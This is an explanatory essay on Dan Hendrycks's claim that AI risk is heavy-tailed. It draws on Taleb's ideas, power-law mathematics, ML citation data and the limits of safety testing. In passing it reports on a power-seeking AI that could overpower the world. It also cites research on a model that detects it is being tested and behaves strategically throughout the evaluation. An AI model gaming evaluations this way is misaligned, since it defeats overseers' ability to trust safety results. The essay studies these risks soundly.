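# Dan Hendrycks's argument that AI risk is heavy-tailed

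## What do "Mediocristan", "Extremistan" and "long tail" mean?

Dan Hendrycks is a machine learning researcher who directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco. He argues that the risk from artificial intelligence is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few rare and extreme events account for most of the expected harm. Averages and past experience are therefore poor guides, he argues, and safety work should begin before anyone has proof of danger. *Tail Events and Black Swans*, a web page that accompanies his textbook, explains that rare extremes can dominate the expected impact when a distribution has a long tail. In November 2026, Constantin reported in *DealBook AGI panel* that Hendrycks had called for a pause in training frontier AI models.

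Much of the vocabulary comes from Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who writes about probability. In *The Black Swan* (2007), he divided random quantities between two imaginary countries, Mediocristan and Extremistan.

### The stadium

Taleb asks the reader to imagine a thousand random people in a stadium, then add the heaviest person they can think of. *Taleb's Concepts of Mediocristan and Extremistan*, a teaching page from Western Oregon University, quotes the passage. Taleb writes that someone three times the average weight would add about half a percent to the total, and that even the heaviest human biologically possible would make up no more than 0.6 percent. (The first figure should be about 0.3 percent, or three parts in 1,003, but this doesn't affect his point.) He then considers wealth instead of weight and adds Bill Gates, at about $80 billion. Gates would hold about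 99.9 percent of all the money in the stadium. Even if each of the other thousand people had $100,000, his share would still round to 99.9 percent.

The glossary of *The Black Swan* defines Extremistan as the province where a single observation can conceivably affect the total. Wealth and book sales belong to Extremistan, and Taleb thinks almost all social matters do too. In Mediocristan, which includes weight, height and calorie consumption, no single observation can meaningfully affect the total.

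Treating one kind of quantity as if it were the other gives absurd results. *Book Review*, an essay on Taleb's book on the blog Slate Star Codex, uses income as an example. If American household incomes clustered around their median of $57,000 as tightly as heights do around theirs, an income of $70,000 would be as rare as a height of seven feet. In fact such incomes are common, and a few people make hundreds of millions a year.

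*Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (Taleb, 2020) gives a sharper test that needs only two people. Suppose two strangers have a combined height of 4.1 metres. The most likely explanation is that both are very tall, at about 2.05 metres each. Now suppose two strangers have a combined wealth of $36 million. The most likely split is about $35,999,000 and $1,000, rather than $18 million each. An extreme total requires several unusual cases in Mediocristan but usually comes from a single case in Extremistan. This matters to insurers because they can spread their risk only when large losses come from many events. Taleb advises them never to write an uncapped policy where there is a risk of catastrophe.

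### Thin tails, heavy tails and power laws

The tail of a distribution is the part far from its centre. Tails differ in how fast P(X > x), the chance that a quantity X exceeds a value x, falls as x grows. For the normal distribution, or bell curve, it falls very quickly. The chance of landing more than three standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) above the average is about 1 in 740, and the chance of landing more than six above is about 1 in a billion.

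The exponential distribution marks the border between thin and heavy tails. Its P(X > x) falls as e^(−λx) for some rate λ, so each fixed step along x divides the probability by the same factor. In a heavy-tailed distribution, P(X > x) falls more slowly than every such curve, however small λ is, while in a thin-tailed one it falls at least as fast as some such curve. Hendrycks says "long-tailed" where others say "heavy-tailed". Mathematicians define "long-tailed" slightly more narrowly, but the difference doesn't affect his argument. Taleb writes of "thick" and "fat" tails instead.

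Taleb puts the natural boundary between Mediocristan and Extremistan at the subexponential distributions, a class that includes practically all the heavy-tailed distributions in common use. For large x, the chance that the sum of several independent draws from one of these distributions exceeds x is practically equal to the chance that the largest single draw does, which is the exact form of the test with the two strangers.

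The standard example is the power law, or Pareto distribution. Its name comes from the economist Vilfredo Pareto, who plotted the fraction of people whose landholdings exceeded a given size. *On the Statistical Physics of Wealth Distribution* (2025) defines it by that same fraction. Above a minimum value x_m,

P(X > x) = (x_m / x)^α

The tail exponent α determines how quickly the chance of exceeding x falls as x grows. Doubling x divides that chance by 2^α, however large x is. Taleb illustrates this with a table of wealth in which α is 2: one person in 62.5 has more than $1 million, one in 250 more than $2 million, one in 1,000 more than $4 million, and one in 4,000 more than $8 million. On those figures, the chance that two strangers both have more than $4 million is one in a million, and a single stranger with more than $8 million is 250 times as likely. For a normal variable, by contrast,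 two draws beyond three standard deviations are about 1,800 times as likely as one draw beyond six.

The mean of a Pareto variable, its long-run average, is αx_m/(α − 1), but only if α is greater than 1. To see why, divide the range into bands that double in width, from x_m to 2x_m, then 2x_m to 4x_m, and so on. Moving up one band doubles the values and divides their probability by 2^α, so it multiplies the band's contribution to the mean by 2^(1 − α). If α is greater than 1, the contributions shrink and their sum is finite. Otherwise they never shrink, and because there are infinitely many bands, the mean is infinite. The variance averages squared distances from the mean, so each band's contribution changes by a factor of 2^(2 − α) instead, and the variance is infinite when α is 2 or less.

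Every sample has a finite average, even if it comes from a distribution with an infinite mean. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* explains that anyone who keeps taking new samples from such a distribution will occasionally get a huge average, so the average of one sample is no reliable guide to the next. The paper's fit for the intensity of 119 wars between 1816 and 1980, measured as battle deaths relative to population, has an infinite mean, with α at about 0.8. (The paper prints 1.8 because it uses the exponent of the probability density, which is larger by one.) It warns that some of its power-law fits remain unconfirmed. No war can kill more people than exist, so only the fitted curve has an infinite mean, and the real distribution must eventually fall off faster.

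How much the extremes matter at a given α follows from the same formula. The cases above some value x make up a fraction p = (x_m/x)^α of all cases, and they hold a fraction (x_m/x)^(α − 1) of the total. Eliminating x gives the share that the top fraction p holds, for any α above 1:

share = p^(1 − 1/α)

When α is 3, the top 1% hold 0.01^(2/3) of the total, or about 4.6%. When α is 1.16, they hold 0.01^0.138, or about 53%. The second case is the "80/20 rule", under which a fifth of the people own four fifths of the wealth. *Complex systems approach to natural language* (2024) gives the only exponent that produces this rule exactly, which in terms of α is the logarithm of 5 to base 4, or about 1.161.

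| Tail exponent α | Mean, in multiples of x_m | Variance | Share of the top 20% | Share of the top 1% | Cases below the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | finite | 34% | 4.6% | 70% |
| 2 | 2 | infinite | 45% | 10% | 75% |
| 1.5 | 3 | infinite | 58% | 22% | 81% |
| 1.16 | 7.25 | infinite | 80% | 53% | 90% |

### Why the average settles slowly

The law of large numbers guarantees that the average of many independent draws approaches the true mean, provided the mean is finite, but it doesn't guarantee how quickly. When the variance is finite, the typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of draws, so four times the data halves it. For a Pareto variable with α at 1.16, halving the error takes about 150 times the data. According to Taleb, if 30 observations are enough to steady the average of a normal variable to a given level, the 80/20 Pareto needs at least 10^11. The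 exact number depends on how one matches the scales of the two distributions, but the Pareto average converges slowly regardless.

This happens because much of the mean comes from cases that a sample will probably miss. At α = 1.16, the top one in a thousand cases account for about 39% of the mean. About nine in ten samples of 100 contain none of these cases, and the averages of those samples are usually too low. When a sample does contain one, that case alone adds more than half the true mean to the sample's average.

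If the quantity is a loss, the record therefore tends to understate the true average. Taleb gives the example of banks, which seem to make large profits outside a crisis and then lose everything and more when one comes. Where there are enough data, he recommends estimating the exponent α first and calculating the mean from it, because α carries information about large events that have not yet occurred. He and Pasquale Cirillo did this for deaths in violent conflicts and got means 3.3 to 3.8 times the simple average of the record.

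Another difficulty is that we can observe only draws from a distribution, not the distribution itself. A single enormous draw can rule out a thin tail, but a long record without one cannot rule out a heavy tail, because heavy-tailed quantities also spend most of their time near the centre. Taleb gives the example of Argentina's stock market, where the one-day crash on August 12, 2019 was enough to force a thicker estimate of the tail. Revising the estimate toward a thinner tail would take a very long time.

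### Heavy tails with a finite mean

A heavy-tailed loss can have a finite expected value, although the wars example might suggest otherwise. Any Pareto distribution with α above 1 has a finite mean, and the lognormal distribution is an even clearer example. A quantity is lognormal when its logarithm follows a bell curve, which tends to happen when many independent factors multiply together. Its tail falls more slowly than any exponential, so it is heavy-tailed by the definition above, but its mean, variance and all higher moments (the averages of its cubes, fourth powers and so on) are always finite.

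Taleb calls the lognormal one of the strangest things in statistics, because it resembles a thin-tailed distribution when its variance is low and a very thick-tailed one when its variance is high. For example, if the standard deviation of the logarithm is 0.1, the top 1% of cases hold about 1.3% of the total, much as with height, but if it is 2, they hold about 37%. It can be hard to tell a lognormal from a power law in real data, and *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* describes a power law as only one of several models that might fit a very skewed data set. Showing that harm from a technology is heavy-tailed therefore shows that extremes deserve a great deal of weight, but not that the expected harm is infinite, or even large.

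### Black swans and gray swans

A heavy tail describes how often outcomes of each size occur, whereas whether an event is a black swan, in Taleb's sense, depends on what somebody knew beforehand. The name comes from the Europeans who assumed all swans were white until they reached Australia. In the opening pages of his 2007 book, which MacTutor reprints as *Prologue to The Black Swan*, Taleb says such an event has three features: it lies outside regular expectations, because nothing in the past convincingly points to it; it has an extreme impact; and people afterwards concoct explanations that make it look predictable. His example is the attacks of September 11, 2001. He argues that if anyone had thought the risk plausible on September 10, airliners would have had locked bulletproof doors and the attack would not have happened.

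Taleb calls black swans "observer-dependent". Whether an event is a black swan depends on the observer's expectations and hindsight, so the turkey's slaughter is a black swan for the turkey but routine for the butcher.

Nassim Taleb calls extremes that people can partly model "Mandelbrotian gray swans", after the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot. The *Glossary* describes them as events "we can somewhat take into account", such as earthquakes, blockbuster books and stock market crashes, although nobody can work out their properties completely or calculate them precisely. The label also depends on the observer, so a crash that is a gray swan to an analyst who uses a power law is a black swan to one who trusts the bell curve.

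Taleb bluntly separates black swans from fat tails: "it is not about fat tails". Fat tails only make black swans worse, because a surprise does more harm where the extremes are larger. A better catalogue of past earthquakes, for example, changes who will be surprised by the next great one, but not the distribution of earthquakes.

Other writers use "black swan" more loosely. In *Taming Black Swans*, Downey (2023) uses it for any extreme value from a long-tailed distribution. His data include earthquakes, asteroids and market crashes, and he presents statistical tools for predicting such events better. In Taleb's terms, most such events are gray swans. Hendrycks's textbook counts a tail event as a black swan if most people did not see it coming, even if some experts did.

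## Where has Hendrycks used the idea, and about what?

Since 2021, Hendrycks has applied the idea of a long tail to the unusual situations AI systems encounter, the influence of researchers, the balance of power among AI agents, and the harm AI could do. These are separate claims. For example, citation counts can show that a few researchers have most of the influence, but we can't use them to estimate how large an AI accident could get.

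### Rare inputs and large shocks

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) sets out a research agenda for making machine learning (ML) safer, with an emphasis on "long-term and long-tail risks". One of its four problem areas is robustness, the ability of a system to keep working in unusual or hostile conditions.

The paper's main example is the stop sign. A sign may be tilted, partly hidden or shown on an LED panel. A driver should ignore some signs, such as one on a shirt or the side of a bus, or one that a traffic officer is holding upside down. Each oddity is rare, but there are a great many of them. If 10,000 kinds of odd sign each made up one in 10 million of the signs on the road, a car would still meet an odd one about every thousand signs. According to the paper, petabytes of driving data had not made models reliable in such cases, but it was written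 before driverless taxis ran at today's scale.

Another example is the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading systems overreacted to unusual market movements and set off a feedback loop that wiped about a trillion dollars off share values in minutes. Most of it came back the same day. The paper calls both this and unusual stop signs long-tail events, but they are long-tailed in different ways. Stop signs are a problem because there are many rare kinds of them, and misreading one usually leads to a single crash at worst. The Flash Crash was one event of extreme size, which is what Taleb means by Extremistan. A carmaker could have a serious problem with rare signs even if road deaths as a whole belonged to Mediocristan.

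Hendrycks and colleagues also claim that long-tail robustness "requires more than human-level robustness". They point to the 2008 financial crisis and COVID-19, which even large groups of people struggled to contain. A system that only matched people would presumably fail in the same situations. Hendrycks and colleagues also expect future systems to work in larger and more connected environments, where feedback loops will produce more extreme events than today's. The two crises suggest that human performance is too low a standard for shocks of that size, but not for recognizing stop signs, since human drivers have no trouble with a sign on a T-shirt.

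The paper proposes stress tests that include simulated disasters, random shocks that permanently change an environment, and settings where a system's own outputs come back to affect it. Test designers can include only what they think of, and training can't prepare a model for everything, so the paper also recommends models that keep adapting after deployment.

It also argues for starting safety work early, mostly for reasons that would apply even if harm from AI were thin-tailed. A report for the US Department of Defense found that about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety come early in development. Flaws in solutions can also take time to find. Kempe's proof of the four colour theorem passed peer review and stood for years before anyone found the error.

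### The citation data

In 2022 Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside wrote *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a series of posts about how ML research could reduce existential risk. The second post describes the ML field and applies the idea of a long tail to influence. Hendrycks and Woodside counted citations to papers from 12 conferences in 2016. For everyone who had led a paper as first author at a top conference between 2016 and 2020, they also counted citations to that person's first-author papers.

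| Share of all citations | Papers from 2016 | Researchers, 2016–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 52.7% | 35.5% |
| Top 0.1% | 30.4% | 13.6% |
| Single highest | 11.6% (of 5,155 papers) | 3.5% (of 26,381 people) |
| Bottom half | 2.8% | not given |

The most cited paper introduced Adam, a method for training neural networks. The most cited researcher was Kaiming He, who led the work on ResNet, a network design for recognising images. The top 1% of papers have almost the same share of citations as the richest 1% have of wealth under the 80/20 rule. But the shares don't match lower in the ranking, because the Pareto distribution behind that rule would give the bottom half about 9%.

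Hendrycks and Woodside conclude that most researchers have essentially no impact, and that it makes sense to focus mostly on the few who have shown they can have a great deal. They accept that luck plays a part but don't think it explains everything. To test this, they took researchers whose first lead-author paper at these conferences came out in 2015, so that all had similar seniority. They compared the logarithm of each person's citations for papers from 2016–2017 with the same figure for 2018–2020. The correlation was 0.55, which squares to about 0.30, so early success accounts for roughly 30% of the variation in later success.

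### Three sources of tail impact

In the fourth post they explain how such lopsided results might come about, starting with factors that multiply. They list eight that affect a researcher's output: time, drive, computing hardware, collaborators, the collaborators' efficiency, taste, cognitive ability and creativity. When factors multiply, a value near zero in any one ruins the result, so taste and ability are worth little to someone with no time. The best results go to the few people who do well on everything. If the factors added up instead, a strength in one could make up for a weakness in another, and results would tend toward a bell curve.

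Their mathematical illustration is that three normal variables have a normal sum but a long-tailed product. This is correct if the variables are independent. Suppose each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The likeliest way for their product to reach a large value t is for all three to reach about t^(1/3) in size. The chance that a normal variable reaches x falls roughly as e^(−x²/2), so the chance that the product reaches t falls roughly as

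e^(−(3/2)·t^(2/3))

Since t^(2/3) grows more slowly than t, the product's tail eventually lies above every decaying exponential curve, so the product is heavy-tailed. Two variables wouldn't be enough, because the tail of their product falls slightly faster than e^(−t). The sum's tail is thin, falling roughly as e^(−t²/6). The product of three is more than six standard deviations above its mean about once in 640 draws, whereas the sum is that far above its mean about once in a billion.

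Multiplication has little effect, though, when the factors barely vary. If three normal factors each average 10 with a standard deviation of 1, the top 1% of products hold only about 1.5% of the total. For the citation data, suppose all eight factors are independent and lognormal, and that someone one standard deviation above the median on any of them (on a logarithmic scale) has twice the median amount. The top 1% of researchers would then hold about 36% of the total and the top 0.1% about 13%, close to the observed 35.5% and 13.6%. The doubling is an assumption chosen to fit the first figure, so only the second figure tests the model. Still, the model shows that fairly ordinary differences between people could multiply into a very unequal result.

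The next process is preferential attachment, in which whoever is already ahead attracts more of what comes next. A student with one successful paper gets better advisers, collaborators and access to computing, and the paper ranks higher in searches. This can create large gaps even without any difference in quality. In a simple model, two equally good papers start with one citation each, and each new citation goes to one of them with a probability equal to its share so far. In the long run the first paper's share is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100%, so there is a one in five chance that one paper ends up with at least nine times as many citations as the other.

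Finally, Hendrycks and Woodside recommend working at the "edge of chaos", between areas so confused that nobody can make progress and areas so orderly that others have already done the easy work. Their main example is designing a metric. Before a good metric exists, researchers can hardly tell whether they are making progress, and afterwards a whole field can work on improving the score. They also suggest doing only one or two unusual things in any project, and keeping a list of failed ideas to retry when conditions change. They call the edge of chaos a heuristic, and unlike multiplication and preferential attachment, it doesn't describe a mechanism from which one could calculate a distribution.

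### What citations leave out

Hendrycks and Woodside concede much of the objection that citations measure attention, which compounds early luck. They write that citations don't capture good mentoring or talks, that influence is only imperfectly related to value, and that some people have high counts because they were on a large laboratory's paper. They describe an imaginary researcher who starts a fad with a flawed paper, gains collaborators and a management job, and remains eminent long after the fad passes. They say that to judge ability, one should divide a researcher's output by the resources behind it. They use citations anyway because they know of no better measure that covers thousands of people who have never met.

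These concessions weaken the inference from unequal citations to unequal ability. The correlation of 0.55 controls for seniority but not for resources, and preferential attachment would produce a positive correlation even among equally able people. Chance also affects who gets ahead early on. In a 2014 experiment at the NeurIPS conference, two committees reviewed the same sample of papers, and each rejected 57% of the papers that the other accepted, compared with the 77.5% expected from purely random decisions.

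Even real ability may not last. Hendrycks and Woodside observe that most of the leading ML researchers of earlier periods lost their edge when deep learning replaced the methods they were good at. The most cited work in the data, Adam and ResNet, made neural networks work better in general. In the fourth post, Hendrycks and Woodside warn safety researchers against speeding up general capabilities and want them to leave such work to others. The data are strong evidence that influence in ML is heavy-tailed, but much weaker evidence that benefits to safety are, or that past citations will identify who provides them.

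### Risk in the same posts

The series contains less about how harm is distributed. The opening post argues that preventing catastrophes takes more than technical work, but it makes no claim about tails. In the second, Hendrycks and Woodside say that deep learning is prone to surprises because it is complicated, opaque, interconnected and quick to change. In the third, they write that people systematically neglect tail risks, and they want organisations to be preoccupied with failure, "especially black swan events".

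The third post also advises funders to increase their exposure to black swans, which here means successes. The authors expect a few grants to produce most of the benefit and doubt that anyone can pick them all in advance. The two pieces of advice are compatible. A failed grant usually costs no more than the money spent on it, so a funder can afford many failures in the hope of one enormous success, but the loss from an AI catastrophe has no such limit. However, the evidence that successes are heavy-tailed comes from citations, and using the same terms for disasters doesn't make it evidence about them.

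Taleb's terms "mediocristan" and "extremistan" appear only in the fifth post, once each, in a passage about whether one power-seeking AI could overpower the world. Hendrycks and Woodside think a group of cooperating AIs could often restrain it, much as the person with the highest IQ doesn't rule the world. But they concede that the world is becoming less like mediocristan, where the collective dominates, and more like extremistan, where the top few do. The heavy-tailed quantity here is power. They give no data for the trend and conclude only that the smartest model would not automatically win.

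Another part of the post does connect power to harm. If a single agent could destroy humanity, a single failure could be an existential catastrophe, whereas spreading power among several agents could make their failures more independent. If the agents did fail independently, the total harm would move some way toward Mediocristan. The fifth post includes, among the criticisms of its own proposals, the worry that cooperation makes agents more connected, so that failures spread faster and tail events become more extreme. The post doesn't necessarily endorse every criticism it lists, but the 2021 paper itself makes much the same point about connected environments.

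### From existential risk to the textbook

Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika wrote *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) as a supplement to the series. They criticise AI research for having no systematic discussion of how to manage long-tail risks, among which they include speculative long-term ones. This extends his use of the idea to existential risk. One appendix covers hazards such as weaponised AI and deceptive systems, and another contains "X-Risk Sheets", questions for analysing how a piece of research might affect existential risk. Calling an existential catastrophe a tail risk means that it would be rare and extremely bad, but doesn't specify how likely intermediate harms are, which one would need to know to draw the distribution.

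Hendrycks's online course, *Intro to ML Safety*, has a lecture called "Black Swans". Its syllabus entry lists "extremistan" along with unknown unknowns, long-tailed distributions and multiplicative processes. The posts had used multiplication to explain successful research, but the course covers it in the unit on hazard analysis.

Hendrycks's textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024), covers tail events and black swans in section 4.7, in the chapter on safety engineering. It treats attention to rare, high-impact events as part of any competent risk management and applies the idea directly to AI risk. A table in the section contrasts thin and long tails in six ways, most of them taken from a longer table in *The Black Swan*.

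| Textbook: thin tails | Textbook: long tails | Closest contrast in Taleb |
|---|---|---|
| The top few get a proportionate share | The top few get a disproportionate share | Winners get a small slice, or almost everything |
| The whole group determines the total | A few extremes determine the total | The same, with the same labels: "tyranny of the collective" and "tyranny of the accidental" |
| The typical member is close to the mean | The typical member is a giant or a dwarf | The typical member is mediocre, or is a giant or a dwarf |
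| No event grows far beyond the average | One event can outgrow many others combined | Nonscalable, or scalable |
| Values stay within a narrow range | Values span many orders of magnitude | Physical limits apply, or none do |
| A single value is roughly predictable | A single value is hard to predict even roughly | The past is a good guide, or a poor one |

The textbook leaves out Taleb's broader claims about history and society, such as that history "crawls" in Mediocristan and "jumps" in Extremistan, or that our ancestors lived mostly in Mediocristan. It also labels its two columns caricatures, which is fair. In a Pareto distribution that follows the 80/20 rule, half of all cases lie within a factor of two of the minimum, and very few are large. Anyone who guesses that the next case will be small will usually be right, but the total is much harder to predict.

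Some heavy-tailed distributions, such as a lognormal with a small spread, barely resemble the table's long-tailed column. So even if AI risk has a long tail, whether the table's other contrasts apply to it depends on how heavy the tail is.

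## If risk has a long tail, which ways of handling it fail?

Hendrycks argues in his textbook that if harm from AI is heavy-tailed, several ordinary ways of handling risk would fail, such as relying on averages, weighing costs against benefits, and waiting for more evidence. Others have argued that fixing problems as they come up would fail too.

### Averages

Hendrycks illustrates the trouble with averages using a chart of imaginary events, most of which have an impact between 0 and 10. The median impact is 3 and the mean is 4. Adding a single event with an impact of 10,000 leaves the median at 3 but raises the mean to 14. These figures imply about 1,000 ordinary events, so the extreme one accounts for about 70% of the total impact.

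Rainfall is a real example. According to Conte and Kelly (2021), Beaumont, Texas, averages about 0.2 inches of rain a day in late August, but in August 2017 it got 39.23 inches in 48 hours. That is nearly a hundred times the two-day average.

The textbook advises readers to think about extremes instead of averages, but it also defines the risk from a hazard as its probability times its severity, and the sum of those products is an average, the expected harm. The two are compatible because expected harm includes extremes that haven't happened yet, weighted by their probability. An average of past events leaves them out, and it takes many events to stabilize when the tail is heavy. Tail events matter to Hendrycks's argument largely because they raise expected harm, and someone who cared only about the median could ignore them.

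Hendrycks also repeats an old saying that nobody should wade across a river just because it is four feet deep on average. The mistake there is to average the depth instead of the harm. A wader who calculated the expected harm, by multiplying the chance of stepping into deep water by the harm of drowning, would stay on the bank.

### Cost-benefit analysis

Hendrycks's next example is a lottery in which 999 tickets out of 1,000 win $15 and the remaining one loses $10,000. The expected gain per ticket is

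0.999 × $15 − 0.001 × $10,000 = $4.985

If the chance of losing is 0.3% instead, the player loses $15.045 per ticket on average. The player breaks even when that chance is 15/10,015, or about 0.15%. Hendrycks concludes that this kind of analysis makes sense only if the probabilities are accurate.

The example shows that small probabilities can matter a great deal, but it doesn't involve a heavy tail, because no ticket can lose more than $10,000. Anyone who watched 10,000 tickets could easily tell the two loss rates apart, because they would expect about 10 losses at the lower rate and 30 at the higher one.

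A heavy tail adds uncertainty about the size of the loss. Suppose $10,000 is only the smallest possible loss, and losses follow a Pareto distribution from there up. The break-even chance of losing falls to about 0.075% if the tail exponent α is 2, and to about 0.02% if α is 1.16. If α is 1 or less, the expected loss is infinite, and no nonzero chance of losing is small enough to break even. The player also has to know α, which is hard to estimate without seeing large losses.

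Even so, the calculation can be useful when the probabilities are vague. A player who thinks the chance of losing $10,000 is between 1% and 10% should refuse the original lottery and doesn't need a better estimate. If the range is 0.05% to 0.5%, the player does need a better estimate, but at least knows which probability to investigate.

### Can anyone estimate a tail?

The textbook goes further and calls the usual statistical tools useless in practice when black swans are possible. Allen Downey, a computer scientist, argues that people can often estimate long tails if they choose a suitable model. His *The Long Tail of Disaster* examines about 800,000 earthquakes in Southern California between 1981 and 2022, four of which exceeded magnitude 7. A bell curve fitted to the magnitudes, which measure energy on a logarithmic scale, predicts only about five earthquakes that large in every 10^18,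 which underestimates their frequency by a factor of about a trillion.

Downey replaces the bell curve with Student's t-distribution, which has a similar shape but thicker tails, and gets a good fit throughout. He then tests the model by fitting it to data from before 2015 and predicting the number of earthquakes over the next seven years or so. The US Geological Survey published its own forecast in 2015.

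| Earthquakes above magnitude | Downey's model | Geological Survey | Actual number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20.6 | 30.5 | 10 |
| 6 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 2 |
| 7 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1 |

These forecasts are useful, though seven years is too short to say much about the largest earthquakes. The two models disagree more beyond the range of the data. Using all the data, Downey's model predicts an earthquake above magnitude 8 about every 43 years, while the Survey predicts one every 522 years. Downey accepts that his figure could be off by a factor of ten.

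In his talk, Downey says that an extreme event becomes a gray swan once someone has enough data and a good enough model to predict its frequency. But he says some black swans may remain unpredictable. Estimating the chance of a solar superflare, for example, requires extrapolating four orders of magnitude beyond the 36,000 flares in his data, and he has little confidence in the result.

A model can also fit the data well but give absurd answers far beyond their range. Downey imagines a world where human height has the same tail as the costs of 125 large disasters. The tallest of 100 people would be about 2.15 metres tall, and the tallest of 7 billion about 1,500 light years. His model of disaster costs has an infinite mean, so it can estimate how often costs exceed a given size but can't give a finite expected cost without an added upper limit.

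Taleb, whose ideas the textbook borrows, has himself estimated the tail for pandemics, with Pasquale Cirillo in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020). They used extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that models the largest observations separately from the rest. For pandemics that killed more than 200,000 people, they estimated a mean of 20.1 million deaths, compared with a recorded mean of 13.9 million. This raised the mean for all the pandemics from 4.9 million to 7 million. But Taleb advises against basing decisions on an expected average or a single estimate when α is below 1, as he thinks it is for pandemics.

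So "useless" is too strong for hazards with a long record. The textbook applies the word to black swans, where it is closer to the truth because nobody can fit a curve to a kind of event that has never happened.

### Waiting for evidence

Hendrycks uses the term "delay fallacy" for putting off action because more information will come. Waiting is often sensible under thin tails, since each observation improves the estimate and no single event does much damage. Under heavy tails, most new observations are ordinary and reveal little about the extremes, and the danger continues while people wait. He gives the example of governments that ignored epidemiologists' warnings before COVID-19 and then all tried to buy protective equipment at once. He concludes that people should invest in AI safety now.

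He also warns against relying on a clean record, and illustrates this with Taleb's turkey. The turkey gets food and shelter every day, so its experience suggests that the farm is safe, until the day it goes to the slaughterhouse.

Statisticians use the "rule of three" to work out how much a clean record proves. If each of n independent trials fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. A thousand trials without a failure therefore exclude, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 0.3%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for drug trials that report no harm, and advises readers to check how carefully the researchers looked for harm. *Missing data as data* gives the example of a city with no reported burglaries. The lack of reports is much better evidence of safety if 99% of residents have answered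 than if 10% have.

Not having seen a failure is therefore some evidence that a system won't fail, but how strong that evidence is depends on the failure rate in question. A system that fails 1% of the time has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of getting through 1,000 trials without a failure, while one that fails 0.01% of the time has about a 90% chance.

Tests of language models also have this limit. According to *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), 2,000 runs of a model typically produce no failures, which by the rule of three excludes only failure rates above about 0.15%. The paper proposes making failures more common, then extrapolating back to the original model. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves that, for any limit on the number of independent trials, there is a rate of harm below which finding no harm can't be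 informative evidence of safety, however varied the prompts are.

The rule of three also assumes that the trials are independent and the risk stays constant, and neither is true for the turkey. After 1,000 good days, the rule would put its daily risk below 0.3%, even if the farmer had already chosen the date. The turkey misunderstands how the farm works, which could happen whether losses were thin-tailed or heavy-tailed. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* considers a similar problem, in which a model detects that it is being tested and uses one strategy throughout the evaluation. Combining more sources of evidence may then add little.

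One reply to Hendrycks is that people can learn about a danger before it strikes. The turkey could find out what farms are for, and Downey thinks predicting superflares will take more astrophysics as well as more data. Suppose a $10 million safeguard would prevent a $1 billion disaster. The technology has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and if it is, the disaster has a 5% chance of happening each year. If a year of research would settle whether the technology is dangerous, waiting for the result costs $10 million in expected losses, plus $2 million for the 20% chance of needing the safeguard. That is slightly worse than paying $10 million now. If the disaster would cost only $500 million, waiting costs $7 million in total, which is better than buying the safeguard now. If the research would reveal nothing, waiting saves money only if people never buy the safeguard.

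Early action can also do harm. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, warn that naive attempts to make AI safer can backfire, and want safety research to improve the balance between safety and general capabilities. The textbook gives the example of rushing into geoengineering to address climate change. The case against delay is therefore strongest for cheap, reversible steps, such as funding research. Holding back a useful technology needs a further argument, because people lose its benefits in the meantime.

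But when a harm grows exponentially, waiting can make the tail heavier. Taleb points out that the growth rate of a pandemic can be thin-tailed even though the number of deaths is heavy-tailed. Suppose an outbreak starts with one case and grows at a constant but unknown rate, which is exponentially distributed with an average of 10% a day. After t days, the number of cases has a power-law tail with α equal to 10/t. So α is 2 after five days but only 1 after ten, when the expected number of cases becomes infinite. (In a real outbreak, the size of the population would limit the number of cases.) Stopping the growth early would keep the tail from getting this heavy, even if nobody had learned the growth rate.

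Hendrycks adds that good precautions can look unnecessary because the disaster they prevent never happens. This "preparedness paradox" is a fair reason not to dismiss safety work after a decade without a disaster, though such a decade doesn't show that the work succeeded either.

### Nines of reliability

The textbook measures reliability in "nines". A system that succeeds with probability p has k nines, where

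k = −log₁₀(1 − p)

A system that gets 99% of its decisions right has two nines of reliability and makes about one mistake in 100 decisions. At 99.9%, it has three nines and makes about one in 1,000. If the chance of failure stays constant, a system with k nines, which is right with probability p, is expected to make 1/(1 − p), or 10^k, decisions by the time it first fails, so each added nine multiplies that number by ten.

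Hendrycks and Mazeika apply this to existential risk. Most systems reach a point where they are reliable enough, but humanity can't tolerate an existential catastrophe even once. Each added nine of reliability would make civilization last ten times as long on average, so they think the benefits of further improvement don't diminish steeply. They acknowledge that this assumes a Poisson process, in which catastrophes occur at random at a constant rate.

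It also assumes that nothing else could end civilization first. Suppose AI poses a 1% risk each year and all other dangers together pose 0.1%. Civilization's expected lifetime is then about 91 years. Adding one nine to AI safety, which cuts the AI risk tenfold, raises it to 500 years. A second nine raises it to about 909, but a third raises it only to about 990. Beyond that point, work on the other dangers would do more good.

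The textbook points out that nines count failures without regard to how much harm they do. A game-playing program and a driverless car can both have three nines (99.9% reliability), but the car's mistakes are much more dangerous. If some failures do far more harm than others, a developer could add a nine by removing many minor failures without removing most of the expected harm.

### Fixing problems as they come up

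*What's Hard About Long Tails?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses an imaginary fire insurer to make this argument. The company earns $2.5 million a month. It faces a claim of N million dollars about every N^1.5 months, so a $5 million claim comes about once a year and a $25 million claim about once a decade. According to the post, the company's expected profit is negative infinity. After each large fire, the company finds a way to prevent similar fires, and within a few decades it has eliminated 95% of fires. Its expected profit is still negative infinity, because the losses come mostly from huge fires that haven't happened yet.

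The numbers don't quite support this. If a claim of at least $N million comes every N^1.5 months, α is 1.5 and the mean is finite. With a minimum monthly claim of $1 million, expected claims are $3 million a month, so the company's expected loss is about $500,000 a month. Preventing the smallest 95% of claims cuts expected claims to about $1.1 million a month, which makes the company profitable. The mean would be infinite only if α were 1 or less, which would mean a claim above $25 million at least every 25 months or so.

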